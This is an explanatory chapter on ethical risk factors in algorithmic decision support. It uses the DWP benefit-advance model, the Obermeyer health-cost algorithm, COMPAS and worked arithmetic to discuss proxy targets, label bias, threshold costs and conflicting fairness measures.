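# Ethical Risk Factors in AI-Supported Decisions

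## How algorithmic advice enters a decision

Decision support is software that gives a score, ranking or recommendation to a person who formally makes the decision. A judge may see a risk score before setting bail, a recruiter may see a ranked list of applicants, and a benefit official may see a claim that a model has marked as suspicious. People now also ask chatbots for similar advice about their own lives. An ethical risk factor is a feature of the system, its users or its setting that makes a morally wrong decision more likely or more harmful. The parties involved are usually the developer, who builds the system; the deployer, the organisation that uses it; the person who reads its output; and the decision subject, the person the decision is about.

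### One decision, stage by stage

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, and in 2024–25 the department paid 1.4 million of these, worth £0.8 billion. Because some requests are fraudulent, a machine-learning model scores requests before the department pays any money. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public DWP record, gives enough detail to trace how a request is handled.

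Algorithmic advice starts with a purpose. The department once made every claimant attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. Before anyone had trained a model, the department made a policy choice to check only the riskiest requests.

Building the model next requires records, which here are the department's own data on past advances. The department withholds most details of these data under freedom of information law. Someone then has to pick a target from the records, which is what the model will learn to predict. A model can learn about fraud only from what an official wrote down, and the department uses the recorded outcomes of earlier requests. Similarly, a bank that wants creditworthy borrowers may settle for predicting the chance of a missed payment, an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023).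 A recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters is called a proxy target. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), which draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, describes translating a business goal into a target as discretionary work. Different translations of the same goal can raise quite different ethical concerns, yet people who assess the finished model often take the choice for granted.

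The trained model then produces a probability that a given request is fraudulent. To turn that probability into advice, somebody must set a threshold, the score above which staff review the case, as Counsel's *Good decision making* describes for this model. Somebody must also decide what the reviewer sees. The DWP does not show its officials the score or tell them that the model sent the case, and it mixes in some requests that the model rated low-risk. The model's advice therefore consists only of sending the case to an official. Another deployer could use the same model but put a red banner and a percentage at the top of the file.

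The official looks at the available information and approves or declines the request. The DWP told Parliament in a letter that officials had refused about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million.

Finally, someone records the outcome. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025) counts a referral as correct if the official then refused payment, which means that a human agreed with the referral, not that fraud was proven. The Guardian's diagram of the department's system, *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023), shows the review outcome going back into the algorithm.

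Something can go wrong at each of these stages, and a remedy for one problem may not fix another. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. The first finds that her smile detector misses more women than men, so she collects more pictures of women, and the results for women improve. The second has a model that seldom rates women as suitable job candidates. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes, because his model learned from people's ratings of candidates and the new ratings have the same slant. Calling both problems "biased data" hides the fact that they have different causes.

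### When advice is really a decision

In a fully automated decision, the system's score determines the outcome without human involvement. European data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Deployers therefore have a reason to describe their systems as advisory.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score already counts as a decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions. But the referring court found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient, which the judges treated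 as drawing strongly on it.

Some British employers also seem to be automating hiring decisions that they think their software only supports. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers. Most thought that their recruitment tools were decision support, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The ICO's report, *Recruitment rewired*, concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings can't be used to estimate a national rate. Another law firm's note, Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room*, says human involvement is meaningful if a person can genuinely influence the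 outcome before it takes effect and has the authority and competence to change it.

On that test a system can stop being decision support without anyone touching the software. A month of staff shortages might be enough.

### Scores and answers

A statistical score and a chatbot's answer are both advice, but they are produced differently. The advances model gives one number per request, and an auditor can later compare those numbers with what happened. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is trained on an enormous body of writing and generates text piece by piece. Usually nobody has chosen a target for the particular decision, and there may be no threshold. Instead, the wording affects how strongly the advice pushes a reader to act, as in the difference between "you should report this" and "you might consider reporting this."

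A chatbot's answer depends partly on how the user phrases the question, and it usually comes with reasons that may have nothing to do with how the model produced it. Error rates for such advice exist only where someone has tested the model on a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and many of the questions people ask a chatbot have no agreed answer. Language models can also produce scores, for instance when an employer has one grade job applications from 1 to 10, and these need the same scrutiny as any other score.

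### Counting the errors

Simple arithmetic helps in interpreting scores. Suppose a benefit office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are wrongful. Its model flags 500 for review, and 100 of those are wrongful.

| | Wrongful claims | Proper claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,400 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged people who have the predicted trait, which here is 100 of 500, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses. Here it misses 100 of 200, so half the wrongful claims get through. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags, which is 400 of 9,800, or about 4.1%.

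People often confuse the first and last of these. "The model wrongly flags only 4% of honest claimants" and "four out of five people it flags are honest" are both true of this office, and both describe the same 400 people. The percentages differ so much because proper claims outnumber wrongful ones by 49 to 1, so even a small share of the proper claims is more than a large share of the wrongful ones. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because the model classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 claims correctly, or 95%, while a model that never flagged anybody would score 98%.

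Officials do work with ratios similar to a precision of 20%, although that may look very low. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 under Targeted Case Review, a DWP checking programme, were incorrect. This figure is the hit rate for the whole programme and does not measure the advances model.

These measures do not cover how a flag affects the person. Precision, for example, would still be 20% if a flag stopped someone's rent money for three months. The DWP reports a median delay of one day for requests that the advances model referred and officials then approved.

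### What counts as a moral failure

Any scheme that handles 10,000 claims will make mistakes, so a mistake alone is not a moral failure, but causing avoidable harm is. The office failed the 400 legitimate claimants if it left them without money when it could have paid them, at tolerable cost, while it checked their claims.

A scheme can also spread its errors unfairly. The DWP assessment found that the advances model referred requests from claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for those aged 35 to 44, but that officials who reviewed the referrals were 0.58 times as likely to refuse payment to the older group. The older group's requests were therefore checked and then approved at more than 2.8 times the younger group's rate. The department judged concerns about unfair treatment minimal, partly because the delays were short, but it also undertook to retrain the model. Better evidence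 would not necessarily settle such a dispute. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* points out that an action can be discriminatory through its effect on a protected group even when the evidence behind it is conclusive and open to scrutiny.

A third failure is a decision that nobody can justify to the person it affects. When OQ asked about her score, SCHUFA gave her the number and a broad outline of its methods but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. The CJEU observed that lenders generally do not have that information either, so OQ had no way to find out whether the loan refusal was sound.

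The fourth is a wrong that nobody takes responsibility for. When an applicant complains about being refused a loan, the credit agency says that the lender decided, the lender says that the score was too low, and neither deals with the complaint.

Someone can be wronged without ending up worse off. In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish harms from wrongs. A reckless driver who hits nobody has done wrong but may have harmed no one. They define ethical risk as the possibility that someone connected with an AI system will fail in an ethical responsibility towards someone else connected with it. They also separate the party that decides about a risk from the party that gains by it and the party exposed to it. A passenger in a self-driving taxi chose to get in, but pedestrians on the same street had no such choice and cannot keep the taxi off their roads, short of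 campaigning for a ban.

Benefit claimants are mostly in the pedestrian's position. The office picks the model and the threshold. Taxpayers gain from the fraud it stops, and so do the 9,400 proper claimants who escape a check that everybody might otherwise face. The 400 bear the burden, and nobody asked them. This dependence is not automatically abuse. Douglas and colleagues allow that it need not become domination if effective rules known to both sides limit the decision-maker's power, or if the decision-maker must answer to those exposed.

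### Embedding and amplifying

Advice can carry a moral failure in two ways. The first is embedding, where the advice itself contains the failure. Suppose officials in one town have for years refused market traders' claims with little justification, and a developer trains a model on those refusals. The model gives market traders high scores, so the list of flagged claims reproduces the officials' prejudice.

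Advice amplifies an existing failure when it makes that failure larger, more frequent or harder to correct. If a deployer sends a model that is prejudiced against market traders to 50 towns, officials who never had anything against traders will start checking them. An even-handed model can also amplify a failure. An official who already distrusts traders might receive an even-handed list, approve the shopkeepers it flags and refuse the traders it flags. When a trader appeals, the official can point to the computer referral, which makes his refusal harder to overturn, even though an inspection would find nothing wrong with the list.

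An auditor can often detect an embedded failure by examining the advice, but has to compare decisions made with and without the advice to detect amplification.

### Compared with what?

That second comparison is the fair one for judging advice in general. Unaided officials also miss fraud and treat some groups worse than others, so an error rate alone is little help in judging whether the advice did harm. Suppose the staff of the invented office had picked 500 claims themselves. If 60 of those had turned out to be wrongful, the model's 100 would be an improvement, with 40 more wrongful claims caught and 40 fewer honest people under suspicion. If staff had found 130, the model would have made the service worse, although its precision would be 20% in both cases.

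Deployers often publish an easier comparison than one with unaided human judgment. The DWP assessment reports that its model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent requests as a random control sample. It describes the sample as half high-risk and half low-risk requests, which is puzzling, because the high-risk half cannot have more than twice the fraud rate of the whole sample. Presumably someone reweighted the halves. The sample does not measure how well officials would have chosen requests without the model, or how much fraud the old face-to-face appointments caught.

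A model that makes fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than staff can still raise ethical problems. The remaining errors may fall on people who rarely suffered them before. Claimants may also have to deal with an official who cannot give reasons for a decision, when previously an official could have.

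## Learning the wrong target from past records

A model can predict its target almost perfectly and still lead to unjust decisions, because the target is what somebody recorded, such as an official's refusal rather than proven fraud. The gap between the record and the truth becomes unfair when it is larger for one group than for another, though it need not be unfair if it is the same for everybody.

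### When equal scores mean unequal need

Suppose a clinic wants to offer extra nursing to its sickest patients. It has no direct measure of illness, so it trains a model to predict what each patient will cost. Let *H* be the cost of treating a patient's illness properly, *C* the cost that the clinic records, and *e* the difference between them:

*C* = *H* + *e*

The error *e* is zero for patients who get all the care they need and negative for patients who go without. Now take everyone with the same score, *s*, and assume that the model is accurate for both groups, so that recorded costs at this score average *s* in each. Average true need is then *s* minus the group's average error, which means that

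average *H* in group B − average *H* in group A = average *e* in group A − average *e* in group B

If the errors are equal in both groups, they cancel out when the groups are compared. If group B misses more of the care it needs than group A does, group B's error is more negative, and its patients are sicker than group A's patients with the same score.

Suppose groups A and B each have 500 patients and are equally ill. In each group, 100 patients have one chronic condition, 100 have two, and so on up to five. Proper treatment costs $2,000 per condition, which is what group A receives. Group B lives further away, gets fewer appointments and receives only $1,500 worth of care per condition. The model predicts every patient's bill exactly.

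| Chronic conditions | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 2 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |

A score of $6,000 corresponds to three conditions in group A and four in group B. If the clinic has 300 places and fills them from the top of the list, group A gets 200 and group B gets 100. Among people with four conditions, everyone in group A gets a place and no one in group B does. Ranking by number of conditions, with ties split evenly, would have given each group 150. A larger dataset or a better algorithm would not help, because the model already makes no prediction errors.

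### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software that gives patients a risk score to help choose who gets one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

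The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who checked the scores only against costs would have found little wrong.

But Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 among White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. As in the invented clinic, the explanation was lower spending. Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than White patients with the same number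 of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

The paper's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally healthy. The simulation used data on patients' actual health, which a developer doesn't have in advance. The team's experiment with new models, trained on the same data with only the target changed, is a better guide to what a different target can achieve.

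| Target of the new model | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The hospital did not re-run its enrolment, so these changes are in who would have qualified. The last column shows what a health system would give up by switching if it wanted to find expensive patients.

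Doctors corrected little of this bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's own test. The study has no data on whom doctors would have chosen without a score, so it establishes that the algorithm was biased and that a better one was feasible, but not that patients were worse off than they would have been under doctors' unaided judgment.

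The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-audited the case using synthetic records that the original team had released. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, then grouped patients with similar medical histories. The converted score was accurate on average, predicting 1.35 conditions when patients had 1.36. But it understated illness by 0.78 conditions in one group, patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and overstated it in the healthier groups.

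That set held 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the White patients', so part of the racial gap arose because the score worked badly for very sick people of both races and more of them were Black. The rest was a gap between Black and White patients with similar histories. Training on health instead of cost removed all but a small part of the overall gap. The audit also found that a model trained on cost overstated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, which a check by race alone would miss. All of these results come from synthetic data, which may not match the original patients in every respect.

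Organisations still often use cost data to allocate resources or identify high-risk patients, according to *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025).

### Arrests for offences, past choices for merit

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another offence, but the available records show only arrests and convictions. An arrest depends both on what a person did and on how closely the police were watching. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 residents offend in each of two neighbourhoods, and police arrest 40 of those 100 in the more heavily policed neighbourhood and 20 in the other. A model that predicts arrests accurately will rate residents of the first neighbourhood as twice as risky.

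Adding information to a model trained to predict arrests can make it worse at predicting offences. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares two models on simulated data, one that uses only past arrests and another that also uses neighbourhood. The second model is better at predicting new arrests but can be worse at predicting new offences, because it treats living in a heavily policed area as a sign of future crime.

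*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) restates the condition behind this result. A developer should leave out an input if, given the other inputs, it is correlated in opposite directions with the recorded outcome and the true outcome. Suppose two people have one past arrest each, and one lives in a heavily policed area and the other in a lightly policed area. The person in the lightly policed area probably offended more often before getting caught. Living in the heavily policed area should therefore lower the estimate of offending, even though it raises the estimate of arrest. This holds when neighbourhood has little real connection with offending, and arrest data alone can't show whether that is true.

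Testing has the same weakness as training. The criminal risk tools compared in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) all use arrest history, and an evaluator who checks their scores against later arrests relies on the same proxy. The medical case was easier because the hospital had laboratory results, whereas no comparable test can identify an undetected burglary.

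Employers must define merit before they can measure it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) uses an example from the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, in which an employer defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If poorer staff live further from work and depend on unreliable transport, and people with an immigrant background are more often poor, this target will disadvantage people with an immigrant background even if they do the job better. The employer could use supervisors' ratings instead, but these reflect the supervisors' prejudices and exist only for people the employer hired.

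Bias can enter even more directly through past selections. In the 1980s, a British medical school had too many applicants and built a program to sort them, using admission files from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who made the earlier selections apparently had too. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites the British Medical Journal's judgment that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected the bias already there. The case concerns admissions rather than employment, and it cannot show how common the problem is in present-day recruitment software.

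### Why deleting race or sex is not a cure

Removing the sensitive column from the data is not always enough. The algorithm Obermeyer studied never had race as an input, and the invented clinic shows why that did not solve the problem. If the clinic's model received only a patient's number of conditions, removing the group column would work. Patients with four conditions would score $7,000 in both groups, the average of $8,000 and $6,000. But if the model also received last year's bills, it could predict next year's costs more accurately by giving lower scores to patients in group B, who have smaller bills for the same conditions. The scores would return to $8,000 for group A and $6,000 for group B, even though the model was never given the patient's group. Restoring the group column would not help either, because the model would also use it to predict costs more accurately.

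Correlated inputs of this kind are hard to avoid. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a simple classifier could recover a missing column, such as sex or race, from the rest of the data. Given a random man and a random woman from a standard dataset on incomes, the classifier could tell which was which about 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With chest X-rays, the figure was above 99%. Race was harder to recover in a dataset on reoffending, at 69%.

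Language models can pick up such correlations even when nobody gives them a list of data columns. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) audited how a language model rates the urgency of emergency patients. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. Among patients with equally urgent conditions, White patients were more likely than Black patients to arrive by ambulance, so the model may rate them as more urgent even when race is not mentioned.

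A developer can also delete the correlated inputs. Ceccon and colleagues did this one column at a time and found that it weakened the effect of biased records. But the same columns often carry legitimate information. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus describe this dilemma in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A parole model can drop ethnic origin and keep the number of previous offences, but that number reflects biased policing and plea bargaining, so researchers must either throw out nearly everything or keep biased data. Deletion also makes bias harder for auditors to detect. Obermeyer's team could find the gap only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race.

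### Three faults behind "biased data"

People use this phrase when groups are missing from the data or the target is wrong, the problems Suresh and Guttag's two engineers had. They also use it when the records are complete and correct but describe an unjust world.

When a group is missing or scarce in the records, a model fits the patterns of everyone else. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* gives the example of the Framingham score for heart disease, which worked well for White people of European descent but overestimated average risk in other populations. Collecting more data on the underrepresented group helps if the new records are accurate. Image models for skin disease, trained mostly on light skin, do worse on darker skin, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* adds that the dermatologists who label the images are also less accurate on darker skin. Adding more of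 these images without checking the labels would therefore add more wrong labels.

Ceccon and colleagues compared the effects of the two faults. In standard datasets, they either removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, as if a doctor had missed a disease. They then tested each model on unaltered data. The table gives the gap between the two groups' false negative rates, in percentage points, for four of the datasets.

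| Data and disadvantaged group | No change | Group removed entirely | 20% of positive labels wrong | All positive labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Incomes, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin images, darker skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Reoffending, African Americans | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

In the first three rows, getting a fifth of the group's positive labels wrong did at least as much damage as leaving the group out. Neither made much difference in the reoffending data, where the inputs were also poor predictors of race. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field overemphasises under-representation. They suggest that leaving a group out may be better than including it with wrong labels, but the benefit was clearly larger than the variation between training runs in only one of their eight comparisons.

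These results are a good reason not to treat more data as the default remedy, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm each fault does in practice. The unaltered test data were random samples of the original datasets, so they kept any bias already in the labels, and errors in real records do not occur in neat percentages. Leaving people out of the data probably matters most where the same disease or behaviour looks different in different groups, and these datasets may not capture such differences.

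A model can perpetuate past injustice even when its records contain no errors to correct. Kusner and Loftus consider a person with a disability who fails to repay a loan because discriminatory employers would not hire them. The record is correct, and missed payments are the right target for a lender who wants to predict them. But when the model uses that record to assess the next loan application, the employers' discrimination affects that decision too.

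Whether the lender does wrong is open to dispute. It did not cause the discrimination, and refusing a loan that the applicant could not repay may spare them further debt. But the refusal further disadvantages someone whom discrimination has already harmed, and the lender profits from a system that sorts people this way. Kusner and Loftus suggest using a causal model, a map of which factors influence which others, to estimate what repayment would have been without the bias. The borrower would still have to repay a loan made on that basis from their actual income, so somebody, perhaps the state, would need to cover the shortfall.

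Whether a record is a suitable target depends on its use. The hospital's cost data accurately recorded unequal care, and they would have been a good target for planning next year's budget. But the programme used them to find the sickest patients, for which they were the wrong target.

### Changing the target, the measurement or the plan

Choosing another target has the best evidence behind it, since it produced the manufacturer's 84% reduction without a new type of algorithm. Developers can also check for the problem before release. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes auditing what the target measures and for whom, and argues that comparing claims with clinical data by group would have exposed the cost problem in advance. Such checks need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that could identify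 the least biased of three targets for a health model from a sample of 1,024 patients.

The replacement may also be flawed, because a count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, and people who struggle to see a doctor will have fewer diagnoses. The 84% figure is also based on recorded conditions, so it leaves out illness that nobody recorded. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, an audit against a recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome. A fair list does not guarantee fair treatment, because whether patients take up a place also depends on contact, trust and language.

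Better measurement addresses the error directly. A hospital could thoroughly examine a random sample of patients, including some who rarely attend, and a benefit office could investigate a random sample of claims to a higher standard than its usual review. Random selection also avoids learning only from cases that an earlier version of the system chose. These checks cost money, though, and instruments can also be biased. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, miss dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. This error affects any model that uses the readings as inputs. For offending or merit in a job, a good enough measurement may not exist.

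The remaining option is not to build the system. Kusner and Loftus recommend considering this when ethnic origin or another demographic trait influences nearly all the available information, or when earlier corrections failed because people changed their behaviour in response. They doubt that a more accurate model would solve many of the ethical problems of predictive policing. Not building the system avoids making a bad record look like an objective score, and it stops one organisation's prejudice from spreading to others through shared software. But somebody still has to make the decisions. If the medical school had never built its program, the same staff whose choices had trained it would have handled the applications.

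## Moral trade-offs settled inside the system

Even a model that predicts the right thing needs a threshold. The right threshold depends on a moral judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is, though developers often treat it as a technical setting.

### The costs behind a threshold

Let *q* be the probability that a person has the predicted trait. Flagging them is a mistake if they don't have it, which has probability 1 − *q*, and c_FP is the cost of that mistake. Not flagging them is a mistake if they do have it, at a cost of c_FN. The expected cost of flagging is therefore (1 − *q*) × c_FP, and the expected cost of not flagging is *q* × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper option when the second amount is larger than the first, which rearranges to

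flag when *q* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a miss and a wrong flag are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and it makes sense to flag somebody who is probably innocent.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) gives everyday examples of this reasoning. After a bat got into a house, a doctor recommended rabies shots for the baby. The baby very probably did not have rabies, but the disease kills people who go untreated. In another example, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable if Bill sues. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people go free than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, his ratio gives a threshold for conviction of 10/11, or about 91%. In a civil case, wrongly finding someone liable is about as bad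 as wrongly finding them not liable, so the threshold is 50%.

For criminal risk scores, by contrast, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Those ratios imply thresholds of 28% and about 6%. A court that needs 91% certainty to convict a defendant could therefore label the same person high-risk on very weak evidence. That might be reasonable if the label leads to an extra meeting with a probation officer, but is much harder to defend if it leads to jail.

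The rule also works in reverse, because any threshold implies how bad a miss is relative to a wrong flag. Suppose a benefit office has enough staff for 500 checks a month and lowers its threshold until the model flags 500 claims. If the threshold is then 0.1, the office is acting as if a miss were nine times as bad as a wrong flag, even if nobody there has compared the two. If half the staff leave, the threshold goes up and the implied ratio falls, although wrongful suspicion is just as bad for claimants as before.

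Whoever decides how much each kind of error matters will tend to count their own losses. A lender knows how much money it loses on a default, but its accounts don't show what a wrongly refused applicant loses, such as the chance to start a business. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness also encode the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, rather than those of disadvantaged groups. He wants researchers to study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare instead.

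A single threshold also doesn't account for differences in how much the same mistake harms people. A three-week delay in a benefit payment may only inconvenience a claimant with savings but lead to eviction for one without.

### Why the measures conflict

A system usually cannot make the same mistakes at the same rates in every group, which is many people's first idea of fairness. This is because groups differ in their base rate, the share of a group that has the predicted trait.

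Call the base rate *p*. The model correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. Precision, or PPV, determines how many wrong flags come with each correct one, namely (1 − PPV) / PPV. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the group, and dividing by the share without the trait, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate. This is Chouldechova's identity:

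FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The table applies it to two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trait | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| People without the trait | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 46.7% | 20% |

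An innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in the second, even though 60% of flags are correct in both groups, and this can happen without anyone being prejudiced.

A developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 20%, but only by giving up equal miss rates or equal precision across the groups. If precision stays at 0.6, the model will miss 70% of the people in that group who have the trait, rather than 30%. If the miss rate stays at 30%, precision in that group has to rise to 78%, and a flag is then more likely to be correct for someone in that group than for someone outside it. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes.

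These results apply to all predictions, including human judgments (Hedden, 2021, *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*), so removing the software would not remove the conflict. A judge who works without a score faces the same conflict, but usually nobody tabulates the judge's errors.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, using a questionnaire with no question about race. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) covers Broward County, Florida, where courts used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters compared scores with arrests over the next two years and counted any score of 5 or more as higher risk. These are the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants.

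| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, object that the original story gave no clear argument for why unequal error rates are discriminatory, but one is easy to give. Defendants who will not reoffend have done nothing to deserve a higher-risk label, and the Black defendants among them received it nearly twice as often as the White ones. White defendants who reoffended were also more likely to benefit from a mistaken low score than Black ones who did.

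These gaps can turn into unequal punishment. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone above the threshold a heavier penalty. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average penalty for Black defendants would then exceed that for White defendants by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra penalty were 30 days in jail, Black defendants in this group would serve about six days more on average than White defendants. The gap remains under a stricter threshold. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants.

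Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*. Its best argument is that a judge can't know who will reoffend and has only the score to go on. The scores meant roughly the same thing for both races, and flagged Black defendants were slightly more likely to be arrested again than flagged White defendants. Because the base rates differed, an accurate tool with equal precision for both races had to have unequal error rates. Using a higher threshold for Black defendants could narrow the gap in error rates, but a court might then release a Black defendant and hold a White defendant with the same risk.

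Both sides were right about their numbers. Northpointe compared what people with the same score later did, while ProPublica compared the scores of people who later behaved the same way. The identity explains why the error rates had to differ, but it doesn't determine how large the gap may be before a court should stop using the tool, or which group should bear the errors.

The base rates are also open to doubt. They count arrests, which depend partly on policing, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important error in how ProPublica assembled its two-year datasets. Neither side's figures show how the same judges would have treated these defendants without a score, so they can't establish whether COMPAS made pretrial decisions more or less fair.

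### Which measures does fairness require?

If a tool cannot satisfy every measure of fairness, perhaps fairness does not require all of them. Hedden tests eleven measures on an invented case. Each person gets a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. A program reads the labels and predicts heads for every coin whose chance is above one half.

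In room A, 12 people have coins with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 0.125 chance. In room B, 10 people have coins with a 0.6 chance and 10 have coins with a 0.4 chance. If the coins land heads at exactly their labeled rates, each room gets ten heads, so the base rates are equal, but the results still differ.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
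| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The program does worse in room B because the coins there are harder to predict. It doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of their room, so Hedden concludes that fairness cannot require equal error rates. Equal precision, which Northpointe relied on, fails the same test. Of the eleven criteria, only calibration within groups passes. It requires, for example, that 60% of the people who score 0.6 in each group have the trait. Hedden does not think calibration is enough to make a tool fair, and he accepts that other gaps can be evidence of unfairness.

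The obvious objection to Hedden is that race differs from room membership. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a response along these lines, according to which morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden grants that race, unlike room membership, has been a basis of oppression and influences the facts that a model uses. He answers that if even one fair case violates a measure, fairness does not require that measure. His answer is correct if the same fairness requirements apply to every kind of prediction, but they do not if the response summarised by Hertweck is right.

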